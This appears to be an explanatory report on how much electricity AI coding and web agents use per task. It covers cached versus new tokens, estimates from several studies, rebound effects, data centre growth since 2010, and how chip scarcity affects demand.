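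Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran agents built on eight models on 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, searching and reading code took 30 percent of the rounds, editing and debugging 34 percent, and testing 17 percent. Planning at the start and cleaning up at the end took about 10 percent each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code, and nearly all of the difference was input tokens.

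The input grows so large because every call carries the whole history. If an agent makes n calls, starts with c tokens of context and adds d tokens with each call, then:

tokens read = n × c + d × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

An agent that starts with a context of 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per call reads 1.1 million tokens over 25 calls, of which only 68,000 are new. Over 50 calls it reads 3.45 million, more than three times as many.

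*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) measured the growth in reread context over ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, covering 42 sessions and almost a billion tokens. The model reread an average of about 70,000 tokens per call in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last tenth, while output per call stayed roughly constant. Within a single task, the reread context grew only 1.4-fold. Most of the context reread during a task was therefore left over from earlier tasks in the same session.

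Agents can also pass part of a job to subagents, which are separate copies of a model with their own context. The engineer's main logs recorded only each subagent's last call, so they missed nine tenths of the tokens the subagents used. Studies that rely on such logs undercount the tokens used for delegated work.

Agents also use more tokens when they repeat work. Bai and colleagues ran every model four times on each problem. The run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. In the runs with high token use, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The extra tokens did little to improve accuracy, which peaked at moderate token use and then levelled off. The models also used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved, probably because they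 cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop.

### Why token counts overstate energy

Most of an agent's tokens are cached input, which takes much less electricity per token than generated text. Providers store the results of processing earlier input, so only new text needs full processing on each call, but every output token requires running the whole model again.

Cached text still takes some energy, because the chip reads the stored results for the entire context from memory to generate each new token. That energy rises with context length times output length, so the same 400-token reply takes more energy late in a long session than at its start.

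Couch estimated the energy per token for each kind of token from Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a query with about 100,000 input tokens. He assumed that this energy is proportional to Anthropic's prices, which he admits is crude. The table applies his rates to the 25-call example, assuming 500 output tokens per call.

| Kind of token | Number | Share of tokens | Wh per million tokens | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
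| Cached input | 1,032,000 | 93% | 39 | 40 Wh |
| New input, stored for reuse | 68,000 | 6% | 490 | 33 Wh |
| Output | 12,500 | 1% | 1,950 | 24 Wh |
| Total | 1,112,500 | 100% | – | about 98 Wh |

Multiplying all 1.1 million tokens by the output rate would give about 2,170 Wh, which is 22 times too high. The mix in the example is typical of real agents. In the study by Vartziotis and colleagues, cached input made up 94.8 percent of the engineer's tokens. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), a set of experiments with OpenAI's coding agent, each run processed about 186 million tokens, of which 13 million were new.

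The estimate depends heavily on the energy used per cached token, which no developer has published. Couch sets it at a tenth of the energy for a new input token. Vartziotis and colleagues modelled the work inside the chip and calculated a ratio of 28 percent. In their model, a typical call with 153,000 cached tokens takes 3.7 Wh of GPU energy to reread them, compared with about 13 Wh to process them from scratch.

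Three methods give very different totals for the engineer's ten weeks. EcoLogits, a widely used calculator, gives 10 kWh. This is almost certainly too low, because its chip energy depends only on output tokens and so leaves out the energy used for rereading. Couch's rates give about 67 kWh. The chip model of Vartziotis and colleagues gives 248 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585. This is probably too high, because they calibrated the model on requests a hundred times shorter and place their own results towards the top of the plausible range. If rereading takes only as much energy per bit as an H100 uses to stream data from memory, their low estimate falls from 105 to 33 kWh.

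Batching also helps agents less than it helps chatbots. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) found that, for two small open models, the energy to generate a token fell steeply as the batch grew from 2 to 256 requests, but the energy to read a new input token did not change. A busy server therefore saves much more energy on an agent's output than on reading files and test results for the first time.

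### What an agent task uses

In the IEA's estimates, published by Spencer and Singh, a simple text answer from a 70-billion-parameter model takes 0.05 Wh. An agent using the same model takes 1.14 Wh per task, and about 50 Wh if the model also writes out its reasoning. The agent figures are calculations for a moderate task of four to six model calls. They count only GPU electricity, and Spencer and Singh present them as order-of-magnitude estimates.

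The figures build on the AI Energy Score, which tests requests one at a time and so overstates commercial energy use by 4 to 20 times. Correcting for that, and then using Google's ratio of 1.7 to add the energy used by the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling, would reduce 50 Wh to between 4 and 21 Wh. But four to six short calls is a small job for an agent in 2026. Web-browsing agents take 8 to 17 steps on the tasks in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), and coding agents reread far more text than the agent in the IEA's example.

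Records of real sessions are better evidence of what agents do, though the energy use is still an estimate. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather counted his own use of Claude Code over eight weeks in mid-2026. He typed 1,138 prompts, which produced more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens. Three published methods for converting tokens to energy gave 70 to 330 kWh, with a best estimate of 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt.

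| Source | Work | Model calls | Tokens | Electricity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and Singh | moderate task with reasoning | 4 to 6 | – | about 50 Wh | calculated, GPUs only |
| Couch | median coding session | 24 | 0.6 million | 41 Wh | token logs and price-based rates |
| The Climate Brink | average prompt | 12 | 2.9 million | 150 Wh (60 to 290) | token logs and three sets of rates |
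| Vartziotis and colleagues | average task | 5 | 1.3 million | 13 to 330 Wh | token logs and two energy models |
| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | one SWE-bench problem | – | – | 830 Wh | metered, one agent on its own server |

The highest figure in the table, and the only metered one, comes from *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a study of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It was measured on a server running a single agent, which used 63 times as much electricity per output token as the same kind of server handling 16 requests a second. If the whole difference came from the lack of other users, the problem would take about 13 Wh on a busy server. It would actually take more than that, because some of the difference came from rereading a growing context and running tools, which a busy server would also have to do. GPUs drew only 55 to 59 percent of the power, so an estimate that counts GPUs alone,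 like the IEA's, leaves out over 40 percent of the electricity even before cooling.

A coding task in 2026 probably uses between a few tens and a few hundred watt-hours, roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary chatbot query. The IEA's 50 Wh figure falls within this range mainly because its example was small, which offset the inefficient test conditions.

Multiplying an agent's number of calls by the energy of a chatbot query greatly underestimates its electricity use. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a formula of this type, which adds model calls to weighted tool calls and multiplies the total by the energy of a single call. At 0.3 Wh per call, Couch's median session of 24 calls would use about 7 Wh instead of 41. The formula works only if the energy per call is that of an agent's call, which has a long context.

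Failed attempts use electricity too. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore divides the energy of all attempts, including tools and waiting time, by the number of tasks that pass a check. If half the attempts fail, the energy per completed task is double the energy per attempt. A smaller model that uses less energy per token can lose that advantage if it fails more often. The other figures in the table do not account for failure.

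### Three ways agents raise demand

Agents can raise electricity use by doing more inference per task, by making tasks cheap enough that people request more of them, and by working when nobody is waiting for an answer. Strictly, only the extra tasks that people request because of the lower price are rebound.

The increase in inference per task is the easiest change to observe. A plain chat exchange uses around a thousand tokens, while Hausfather's prompts averaged 2.9 million each, so the same number of requests can need far more computing.

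Price elasticity measures how many more tasks customers order when each task becomes cheaper. It applies to agents only when the price of a whole task falls. If the price of a token falls to a third but a new version of an agent uses ten times as many tokens per task, each task costs over three times as much. Customers may still order more tasks, but they would do so because the agent does more for them.

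People can read only so much, which limits how much text chatbots need to generate. According to IEA slides from June 2026 based on the work of Spencer and Singh, the electricity that data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Agents avoid this limit because their output mostly goes to other software or back into their own context. They can also run at night, several at a time. The Climate Brink cites Anthropic's finding that 97 percent of the use of its API follows patterns dominated by automation. Price also matters, since few companies would leave an expensive agent running all night, but removing the limit of human attention is the bigger change.

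The rebound is much larger if falling prices make tasks longer as well as more numerous. Suppose that efficiency gains cut both the electricity and the price per token to a third, that tokens per task rise tenfold, and that the lower price leads people to order 1.7 times as many tasks as they otherwise would. Electricity use then rises 5.7-fold. If better models caused the longer tasks, electricity use would have risen tenfold without the efficiency gain, so the gain cut it by 43 percent. If the lower price caused them, electricity use would not have risen without the gain, so the whole increase is rebound.

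Lower prices may be part of the reason agents use so much inference per task. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes using agents to write a software package in seven programming languages. The agents read 4.73 billion input tokens for about $1,740. Without the discount for cached text, the same work would have cost roughly $19,000. At the $37.50 per million tokens that GPT-4 cost in 2023, it would have cost about $177,000, and a team would probably not have let agents reread 254,000 tokens at every call. Low prices also make it easier to tolerate waste, such as the repeated file edits that Bai and colleagues observed.

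Better models seem to matter more than lower prices. The Claude models that Couch used in January 2026 accepted at most 200,000 tokens of context. By that summer, the engineer's late-session calls were rereading an average of 372,000 tokens, more than the earlier models could accept. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the average price that OpenRouter customers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year, according to Zhang and colleagues, while weekly volume rose about 14,000-fold. The price of a fixed level of capability fell much faster, by 71 percent a year, but even that decline is too small to explain most of the growth in volume, part of which came from many new customers.

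Agents' tasks have probably become longer because cheaper tokens made long tasks affordable and better models made them worth running. This is a judgement, because nobody has measured how many tokens the same agent uses on the same work before and after a price cut. If lower prices account for even a third of the increase in task length, the rebound from agents would be considerably larger than estimates based on the elasticities for tasks.

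### How many agent tasks would fill the data centres

The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 TWh in 2030. At 50 Wh per task, that is enough for:

465 TWh ÷ 50 Wh = 9.3 trillion tasks a year

9.3 trillion ÷ 365 = about 25 billion tasks a day

That is about three tasks a day for every person on Earth. The calculation assumes that the sites run only these tasks, although they also train models. If inference uses 290 TWh, the midpoint of the 230 to 350 TWh range that the IEA's projection implies, the number falls to 16 billion tasks a day.

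| Electricity per task | Tasks a day from 465 TWh | Tasks a day from 290 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Wh | 255 billion | 159 billion |
| 50 Wh | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| 150 Wh, Hausfather's average prompt | 8.5 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 600 Wh, his median session | 2.1 billion | 1.3 billion |

If energy per task fell tenfold, to 5 Wh, agents would have to complete 255 billion tasks a day, or about 30 per person, to use the same electricity. If the number of tasks stayed at 25 billion a day, they would use only about 47 TWh a year. If the electricity needed for a fixed level of performance keeps falling 2.4- to 4-fold a year, today's 50 Wh task would reach 5 Wh in roughly two to three years, well before 2030. By then, however, a typical agent task may be much larger, and one that needed ten times as much inference would again use 50 Wh.

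Programmers alone could not use 290 TWh of electricity a year. Hausfather's use of agents would take about 1.1 MWh a year, about a tenth of what an average American household uses, so it would take over 260 million people like him to reach that total. That would require heavy use of agents across most kinds of office work, or very large numbers of agents running unattended. Video, recommender systems and free chatbots will use part of the electricity, which lowers the number of agent tasks needed.

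Couch used about 75 Wh for each dollar of tokens at list prices. At that ratio, customers would have to spend about $3.8 trillion a year to use 290 TWh. If electricity instead made up 3 cents of each dollar spent, close to the upper limit for AI developers, a dollar would buy about 375 Wh at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and customers would have to spend about $0.8 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Agents could therefore fill the planned data centres by 2030 only if spending on AI grew many times over, or if prices fell much faster than energy per task.

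### What could limit the growth

Cutting waste could greatly reduce agents' energy use per task without new chips. The simplest way is to start each task in a fresh session. Vartziotis and colleagues calculated that this would have cut the tokens their engineer's agent reread by 76 percent and the electricity by 61 percent. These figures are upper limits, because an agent that starts afresh has to find some of the discarded information again. Caching already saves 46 percent in their model, but it can save little more because nearly all of an agent's old context already comes from the cache.

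Agents could use less electricity by running routine steps on smaller models. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's large Opus model uses about ten times as much electricity as its small Haiku model for the same tokens. Hausfather puts the difference at five to seven times. Agents already run some steps on smaller models. Most of the engineer's subagent calls ran on Haiku, so counting the missing nine tenths of the tokens raised the estimated electricity use only 1.6-fold. But a small model may need more attempts or fail, so the saving per completed task is smaller than the saving per token.

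Budgets directly limit how much inference an agent uses on a task. Developers let customers choose how much effort a model spends on reasoning, and some train models to use fewer tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) describes how the training of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, penalises attempts that exceed a token budget for the problem. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy levels off well below the highest costs, so a cap set near that point would lose little accuracy. It is hard to know where to set the cap, because agents are poor at predicting their own token use and consistently guess too low. A trial run gives a better estimate. In the tests of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), one run costing 11 cents predicted spending on other versions of a task to within about 36 percent, compared with 161 percent without the run.

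Companies have a strong reason to apply these savings because tokens cost them much more than the electricity used to produce them. But the money saved can also pay for more inference, which makes the savings less effective at limiting total use. A customer who halves the cost of each task can afford twice as many, and a provider short of chips can sell the freed capacity to someone else. Savings from budgets last only if customers don't spend the money on more inference.

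An agent's electricity use also looks smaller when compared with the energy used by the work it replaces. Hausfather's agents used about 3 kWh on an average day, while a 50-watt laptop uses 0.4 kWh in eight hours. Generating 3 kWh of average American electricity emits about 1 kg of carbon dioxide, as much as an average American car emits in 2.6 miles. Agents that let someone stay home instead of driving to an office would save energy overall.

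A person usually keeps using energy when an agent takes over one of their tasks. A programmer who finishes early still heats a home, probably still commutes, and usually starts on something else. The agent may use less energy per finished piece of work than a human would, but its electricity adds to total energy use unless companies close offices or people travel less. The studies of agent sessions do not measure either of these changes.

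## Whether efficiency has offset growth so far

Between 2010 and 2018, the world's data centres increased their computing by about 550 percent and used only about 6 percent more electricity. In 2025 alone, their electricity use rose 17 percent, and use at AI-focused sites rose 50 percent, although the energy needed for a given AI task was falling faster than it had in the 2010s. These totals show how far efficiency kept pace with growth, but not what caused the growth.

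### The plateau of the 2010s

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that data centres used about 205 TWh of electricity in 2018, around 1 percent of the world total. Other researchers had scaled up old estimates in line with internet traffic or investment and concluded that use had doubled since 2010. Masanet and his colleagues instead counted the servers, storage drives and network devices in use and estimated how much electricity each used, so their figure reflects improvements in the equipment's efficiency.

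Over those eight years, internet traffic rose more than tenfold and storage capacity 25-fold. The number of compute instances, roughly the applications running on the world's servers, rose 550 percent, to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Total electricity use rose only 6 percent, so each instance needed about a sixth as much electricity as in 2010. On average, computing grew about 26 percent a year and efficiency improved about 25 percent a year.

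Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, attribute the sixfold efficiency gain to better equipment, virtualisation, and the move to large cloud data centres. Better equipment contributed the most. IFLScience quotes the researchers' finding that a typical server's electricity use per computation fell by a factor of four, mainly because of better processors and lower power draw when idle. That leaves a factor of roughly 1.5 for the other two causes.

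Virtualisation software lets one server run many applications, each as if it had its own machine. Suppose five servers are each busy 10 percent of the time, and an idle server draws 30 percent of its maximum power. Together they draw 1.85 times one server's maximum. A single server doing the same work would be busy half the time and draw 0.65 times its maximum, a saving of 65 percent. Combining two of these half-busy servers into one fully busy server would save only another 23 percent, and few operators could run a server at full load all year.

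The savings from moving to the cloud are also hard to repeat. A company that moves an application from its own server room, with a PUE of 2, to a cloud site with a PUE of 1.2 cuts the application's electricity use by 40 percent. After that, reducing cooling and power losses could save at most a sixth of the remaining use. Smith and colleagues estimate that the average PUE of US data centres fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024. If every US site reached 1.1, total data centre electricity use would drop by 24 percent, but annual growth of 22 percent, the rate they model for 2025, would cancel that in about 17 months. New AI sites already average below 1.15, so they have little overhead left to cut.

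Processors, by contrast, have kept improving, so the end of the one-time gains explains only part of the change. Demand was also growing more slowly in the 2010s. Wiesner and colleagues argue that search, social media and video streaming each drove rapid growth in computing that slowed once users had as much as they wanted. Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that demand from AI in particular could grow faster than efficiency, and called for investment in new computing, storage and cooling technology.

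### Electricity use since the plateau

The plateau ended several years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so generative AI sped up a rise that was already under way. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) reports that growth in the IEA's data accelerated around 2017 to about 12 percent a year, and attributes this to cloud computing, online media, social media and the rise of AI. The two research groups' totals are reasonably consistent, because an increase from 205 TWh in 2018 to the IEA's 415 TWh in 2024 also works out to about 12 percent a year.

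The same shift occurred in the United States. Berkeley Lab (2025) estimated that US data centres used 58 TWh in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, with demand more than doubling after 2017, largely because of AI servers. The laboratory's 2026 update, by Smith and colleagues, slightly lowers the estimates for recent years. It estimates that use rose 14 percent to 192 TWh in 2024, and models increases of 22 percent for 2025 and 29 percent for 2026. The number of servers in US data centres grew from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million contained accelerators.

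Data centre electricity use rose 17 percent worldwide in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. AI-focused sites accounted for about 52 of the 70 TWh that data centres added. Subtracting them leaves growth of about 6 percent at all other data centres, as much in one year as the whole sector grew in eight years of the plateau. Efficiency therefore no longer offsets growth even in ordinary data centres, although it comes much closer there than at AI sites.

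Company reports give a more direct record, because companies work largely from meters and bills instead of models. Google's electricity demand rose 37 percent in 2025, which Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, calls the largest load growth in the company's history. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) reports that demand at Google's data centres alone rose 38.4 percent, to 42 TWh. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* gives 44 TWh for parent company Alphabet, but that figure includes fuel and the electricity used in offices.

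Microsoft used 37 TWh of electricity in 2025, 24 percent more than in 2024 and more than twice as much as in 2022, according to S&P Global (2026). Data centres that it owns and manages used about 43 percent of that, or 16 TWh. It also leases a growing amount of space from other operators. Emissions would be a misleading substitute for these totals, since Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) reports that Microsoft's emissions from purchased electricity rose 945 percent in 2025, largely because it relied less on renewable energy certificates.

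The best available figure for Amazon and Meta is a combined estimate for 2024. Spencer and Singh estimate that Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh that year, 20 percent more than in 2023. Google's data centres and Microsoft accounted for about 61 TWh, which leaves roughly 50 TWh for Amazon and Meta. That remainder is uncertain because Amazon's share was estimated from its water use.

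| Series | Period | Start, TWh | End, TWh | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, all data centres | 2010–2018 | 193 | 205 | 0.7% |
| World, all data centres | 2024–2025 | 415 | 485 | 17% |
| World, AI-focused | 2024–2025 | 103 | 155 | 50% |
| US, original estimate | 2014–2023 | 58 | 176 | 13% |
| US, updated estimate | 2023–2024 | 168 | 192 | 14% |
| Four large companies | 2023–2024 | 92 | 110 | 20% |
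| Google's data centres | 2020–2024 | 14.4 | 30.8 | 21% |
| Google's data centres | 2024–2025 | 30.8 | 42 | 38% |
| Microsoft | 2024–2025 | 30 | 37 | 24% |

A large company's electricity use can grow quickly even when the world total for data centres does not. TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before* gives an estimate of 4 TWh for Google's data centres in 2014, against 14.4 TWh in 2020. That is about 24 percent growth a year, much of it during the plateau. Businesses were closing their own server rooms and moving the work to companies like Google, which raised Google's electricity use and lowered their own by more. Some of that shift continues, so growth at Google and Microsoft overstates the sector's growth. In 2025, however, the world total was also rising quickly.

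### Tokens, users and revenue

Electricity consumption rose much more slowly than most measures of AI use. OpenRouter's weekly token volume rose 410-fold in the 22 months to October 2026, or about 27-fold a year. If all AI use had grown at that rate while electricity consumption at AI-focused sites grew 50 percent a year, electricity per token would have fallen by a factor of about 18 each year.

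OpenRouter's growth is a poor guide to growth in the whole market, for much the same reason as Google's in the 2010s. The platform is a very small part of that market, and many of its new customers probably used AI elsewhere before. Estimates of the world total differ tenfold, so they can't show how it changes from one year to the next.

The mix of tokens has changed too. Agents mostly reread text that the provider has already processed, which takes far less electricity per token than writing a new answer. At the energy rates that Couch derived from Anthropic's prices, a chat with 500 new input tokens and 300 output tokens uses about 0.83 Wh, or just over 1,000 Wh per million tokens. The 25-call agent task described earlier uses about 98 Wh for 1.1 million tokens, or 88 Wh per million. If customers moved from chats to agents and total electricity stayed the same, the token count would rise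 about 12-fold without any improvement in efficiency. Token counts therefore overstate both the growth in work and the gain in efficiency while agents are spreading.

User counts and revenue avoid that problem. Spencer and Singh report that the major model providers tripled their active users and increased revenue fivefold in a year. Customers on OpenRouter paid about the same average price per token throughout 2025. If the providers' other customers did too, the providers sold roughly five times as many tokens with 50 percent more electricity, so electricity per token fell by about 70 percent.

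The comparison is loose because the revenue comes from a few developers, while the electricity figure covers every AI-focused site, including those that train models or rank social media posts. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025. If the other major providers expanded as fast, electricity per token fell by a factor of only about 1.7.

### How much more work the electricity did

A simple identity connects the electricity total with efficiency:

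growth in work = growth in electricity × gain in efficiency

Spencer and Singh estimate that energy use per AI task falls at least tenfold a year. AI-focused sites used 1.5 times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2024, so if the estimate is right, they did at least 15 times as much work. This result depends almost entirely on the efficiency figure, and there are several estimates of it.

| Efficiency gain in a year | What it describes | Implied growth in work |
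|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | leading chips, computing per watt | 2-fold |
| 2.4-fold | fixed level of performance, low estimate | 3.6-fold |
| 4-fold | fixed level of performance, high estimate | 6-fold |
| 10-fold | one fixed AI task, IEA | 15-fold |

Fifteenfold is an upper-end estimate, because the tenfold gain is for a fixed task and the sites' mix of work changes. Much of the best evidence for the tenfold gain comes from text answers. Google's data centres used 38 percent more electricity in 2025. If the company's 33-fold fall in energy per text prompt applied to everything they do, they would have done about 45 times as much work, which is implausible because chatbot prompts are only a small part of that work.

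Efficiency may have improved much less for training, video and recommender systems than for text answers. Suppose half of the electricity in 2024 went to work whose efficiency rose only as much as that of the chips, 35 percent in a year, and the other half went to work that became ten times as efficient. If electricity use rose by 50 percent in each half, the first half did about twice as much work and the second 15 times as much, for an average of about 8.5 times.

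Even if computing work has risen fifteenfold, the number of finished requests may have risen much less. For example, a service might handle 1,000 short answers and 10 agent jobs in one year, with each job taking 100 times as much electricity as an answer. The next year, each answer and each job takes a tenth as much electricity as before, while the service's total electricity use rises by half. If the number of answers doubles, the remaining electricity is enough for 280 jobs. The service has then done 15 times as much computing work, measured by the electricity it would have taken the year before, but completed only 2.3 times as many requests. Electricity data don't measure whether those requests are worth 15 times as much to customers.

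Hardware data give a separate estimate of the growth in work. Fifty percent more electricity supports about twice as much computing if chips do 35 percent more per watt. Epoch AI's count of chips suggests that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, although many of the new chips ran for only part of the year. Spencer and Singh also cite research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in a year. If that rate also applies to running finished models, combining it with the two- to threefold growth in computing means that work grew six- to ninefold.

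Based on these estimates, a four- to ninefold rise is more likely than a fifteenfold one. In every case, the efficiency gain would have had to be 1.5 times as large to keep electricity use flat. A fourfold gain, for example, needed to be sixfold, and a tenfold gain fifteenfold.

The plateau therefore ended mainly because computing grew faster. Efficiency improved about 25 percent a year in the 2010s, and even the lowest estimate for AI in 2025 is higher. But computing grew about 26 percent a year in the 2010s, while AI work at least doubled in 2025. Smith and colleagues similarly conclude that growing demand for computing in the United States has "more than offset" the gains from newer hardware.

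Efficiency has offset much of the growth in AI work but not all of it. This holds whether customers bought more because inference became cheaper, because models improved or because companies built AI into more products. It is not evidence of backfire, because showing backfire would require knowing how much electricity AI would have used without the efficiency gains.

### Whether scarce chips change the question

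Some of the reasoning about price and demand may not apply while chips are in short supply. If operators keep every chip they can buy running at full power, the sector's electricity use depends on the number of chips, the power each draws and the PUE of the buildings. Software that doubles the tokens each chip produces would then double the sector's output without changing its electricity use.

Under these conditions, the price elasticity of demand affects only the price at which the extra tokens sell. To sell twice as many tokens, providers would have to cut the price by 63 percent if the elasticity is 0.7, or by 37 percent if it is 1.5. The rebound is exactly 100 percent in both cases, as it is for a site that cannot get more power from the grid.

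There is good evidence that chips are scarce. Analysts at the research firm IDC told Smith and colleagues that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, currently limits the market. Memory is also scarce. Spencer and Singh note that chip manufacturers' share prices kept rising after October 2025, when those of cloud companies and chip designers stalled.

However, the argument goes too far in assuming that scarce chips are always busy. Many inference servers are lightly used outside peak hours. If they use an average of only 20 percent of their computing capacity, as Smith and colleagues assume for 2030, chips are scarce for a few hours a day and plentiful the rest of the time.

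The table shows what happens when software doubles the output of an inference server that is busy 20 percent of the time. The calculation uses Smith and colleagues' assumption that an idle server draws 20 percent of its maximum power.

| Customers' response | Time busy | Average draw, share of maximum | Change in electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work | 10% | 28% | 22% lower |
| Twice as much work | 20% | 36% | none |
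| Six times as much work, much of it in quiet hours | 60% | 68% | 89% higher |

Even if no operator can buy another chip, customers' response still determines whether these servers use more or less electricity. Agents that run overnight could almost double the electricity use of the existing inference servers. The table also shows that if demand does not respond at all and the number of servers stays the same, halving the computing needed for each answer saves only 22 percent of the electricity, because idle servers still draw power. The rest of the saving comes only if operators then buy fewer servers.

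Some efficiency gains save electricity when chips are scarce. If an operator with a fixed number of accelerators improves its cooling and lowers its PUE from 1.2 to 1.1, its electricity use falls by 8 percent, because it has no additional chips to run on the saved power. At a site with plenty of chips but a full grid connection, the operator would use the saved power to run more servers, so total electricity use would not fall.

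The scarce-chip argument is strongest for training clusters, where researchers usually have more experiments waiting than the computers can run. It also holds for inference at the busiest hour. It is weaker for inference over a year, and weaker still over several years, because the number of chips is not fixed for long. If demand is elastic, more output per chip raises the revenue each chip earns, which encourages companies to order more chips and manufacturers to build factories. Doubling the output of the existing chips would raise revenue by 26 percent with the elasticity of 1.5, but with 0.7 it would cut revenue by 26 percent unless better models or new uses raised demand at the same time. The elasticity therefore affects electricity use later, through investment.

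The shortage could end if manufacturers catch up with demand, which for memory is unlikely before late 2027, or if buyers order fewer chips because AI does not earn enough to pay for them. Spencer and Singh report signs of the second in China, where senior officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment in data centres and developers have cancelled many projects.

A fall in investment would not immediately leave chips idle. Once a company has paid for a server, it gains by running it at any price that covers electricity and other running costs. Electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the yearly cost of an AI data centre, so providers could cut prices a long way before switching servers off. An oversupply of chips would therefore make inference very cheap before it reduced electricity use.

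The stock of servers would also keep growing for some time. Suppose purchases had been rising 50 percent a year, each year's servers draw the same power per dollar, and servers last five years. Most of the servers in use would then be new, and the stock would equal only about 2.6 years of purchases at the current rate. If purchases stopped growing, the stock would still almost double over the next four years. To keep the stock from growing in the first year, buyers would have to cut orders by about 80 percent, since only the few servers bought five years earlier would retire.

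After a cut that deep, software gains could start to reduce electricity use. If no customers were waiting for computing, a provider that needed half as many servers for the same work could turn the others off or not replace them. The electricity saved would depend on how much more inference customers bought as the price fell.
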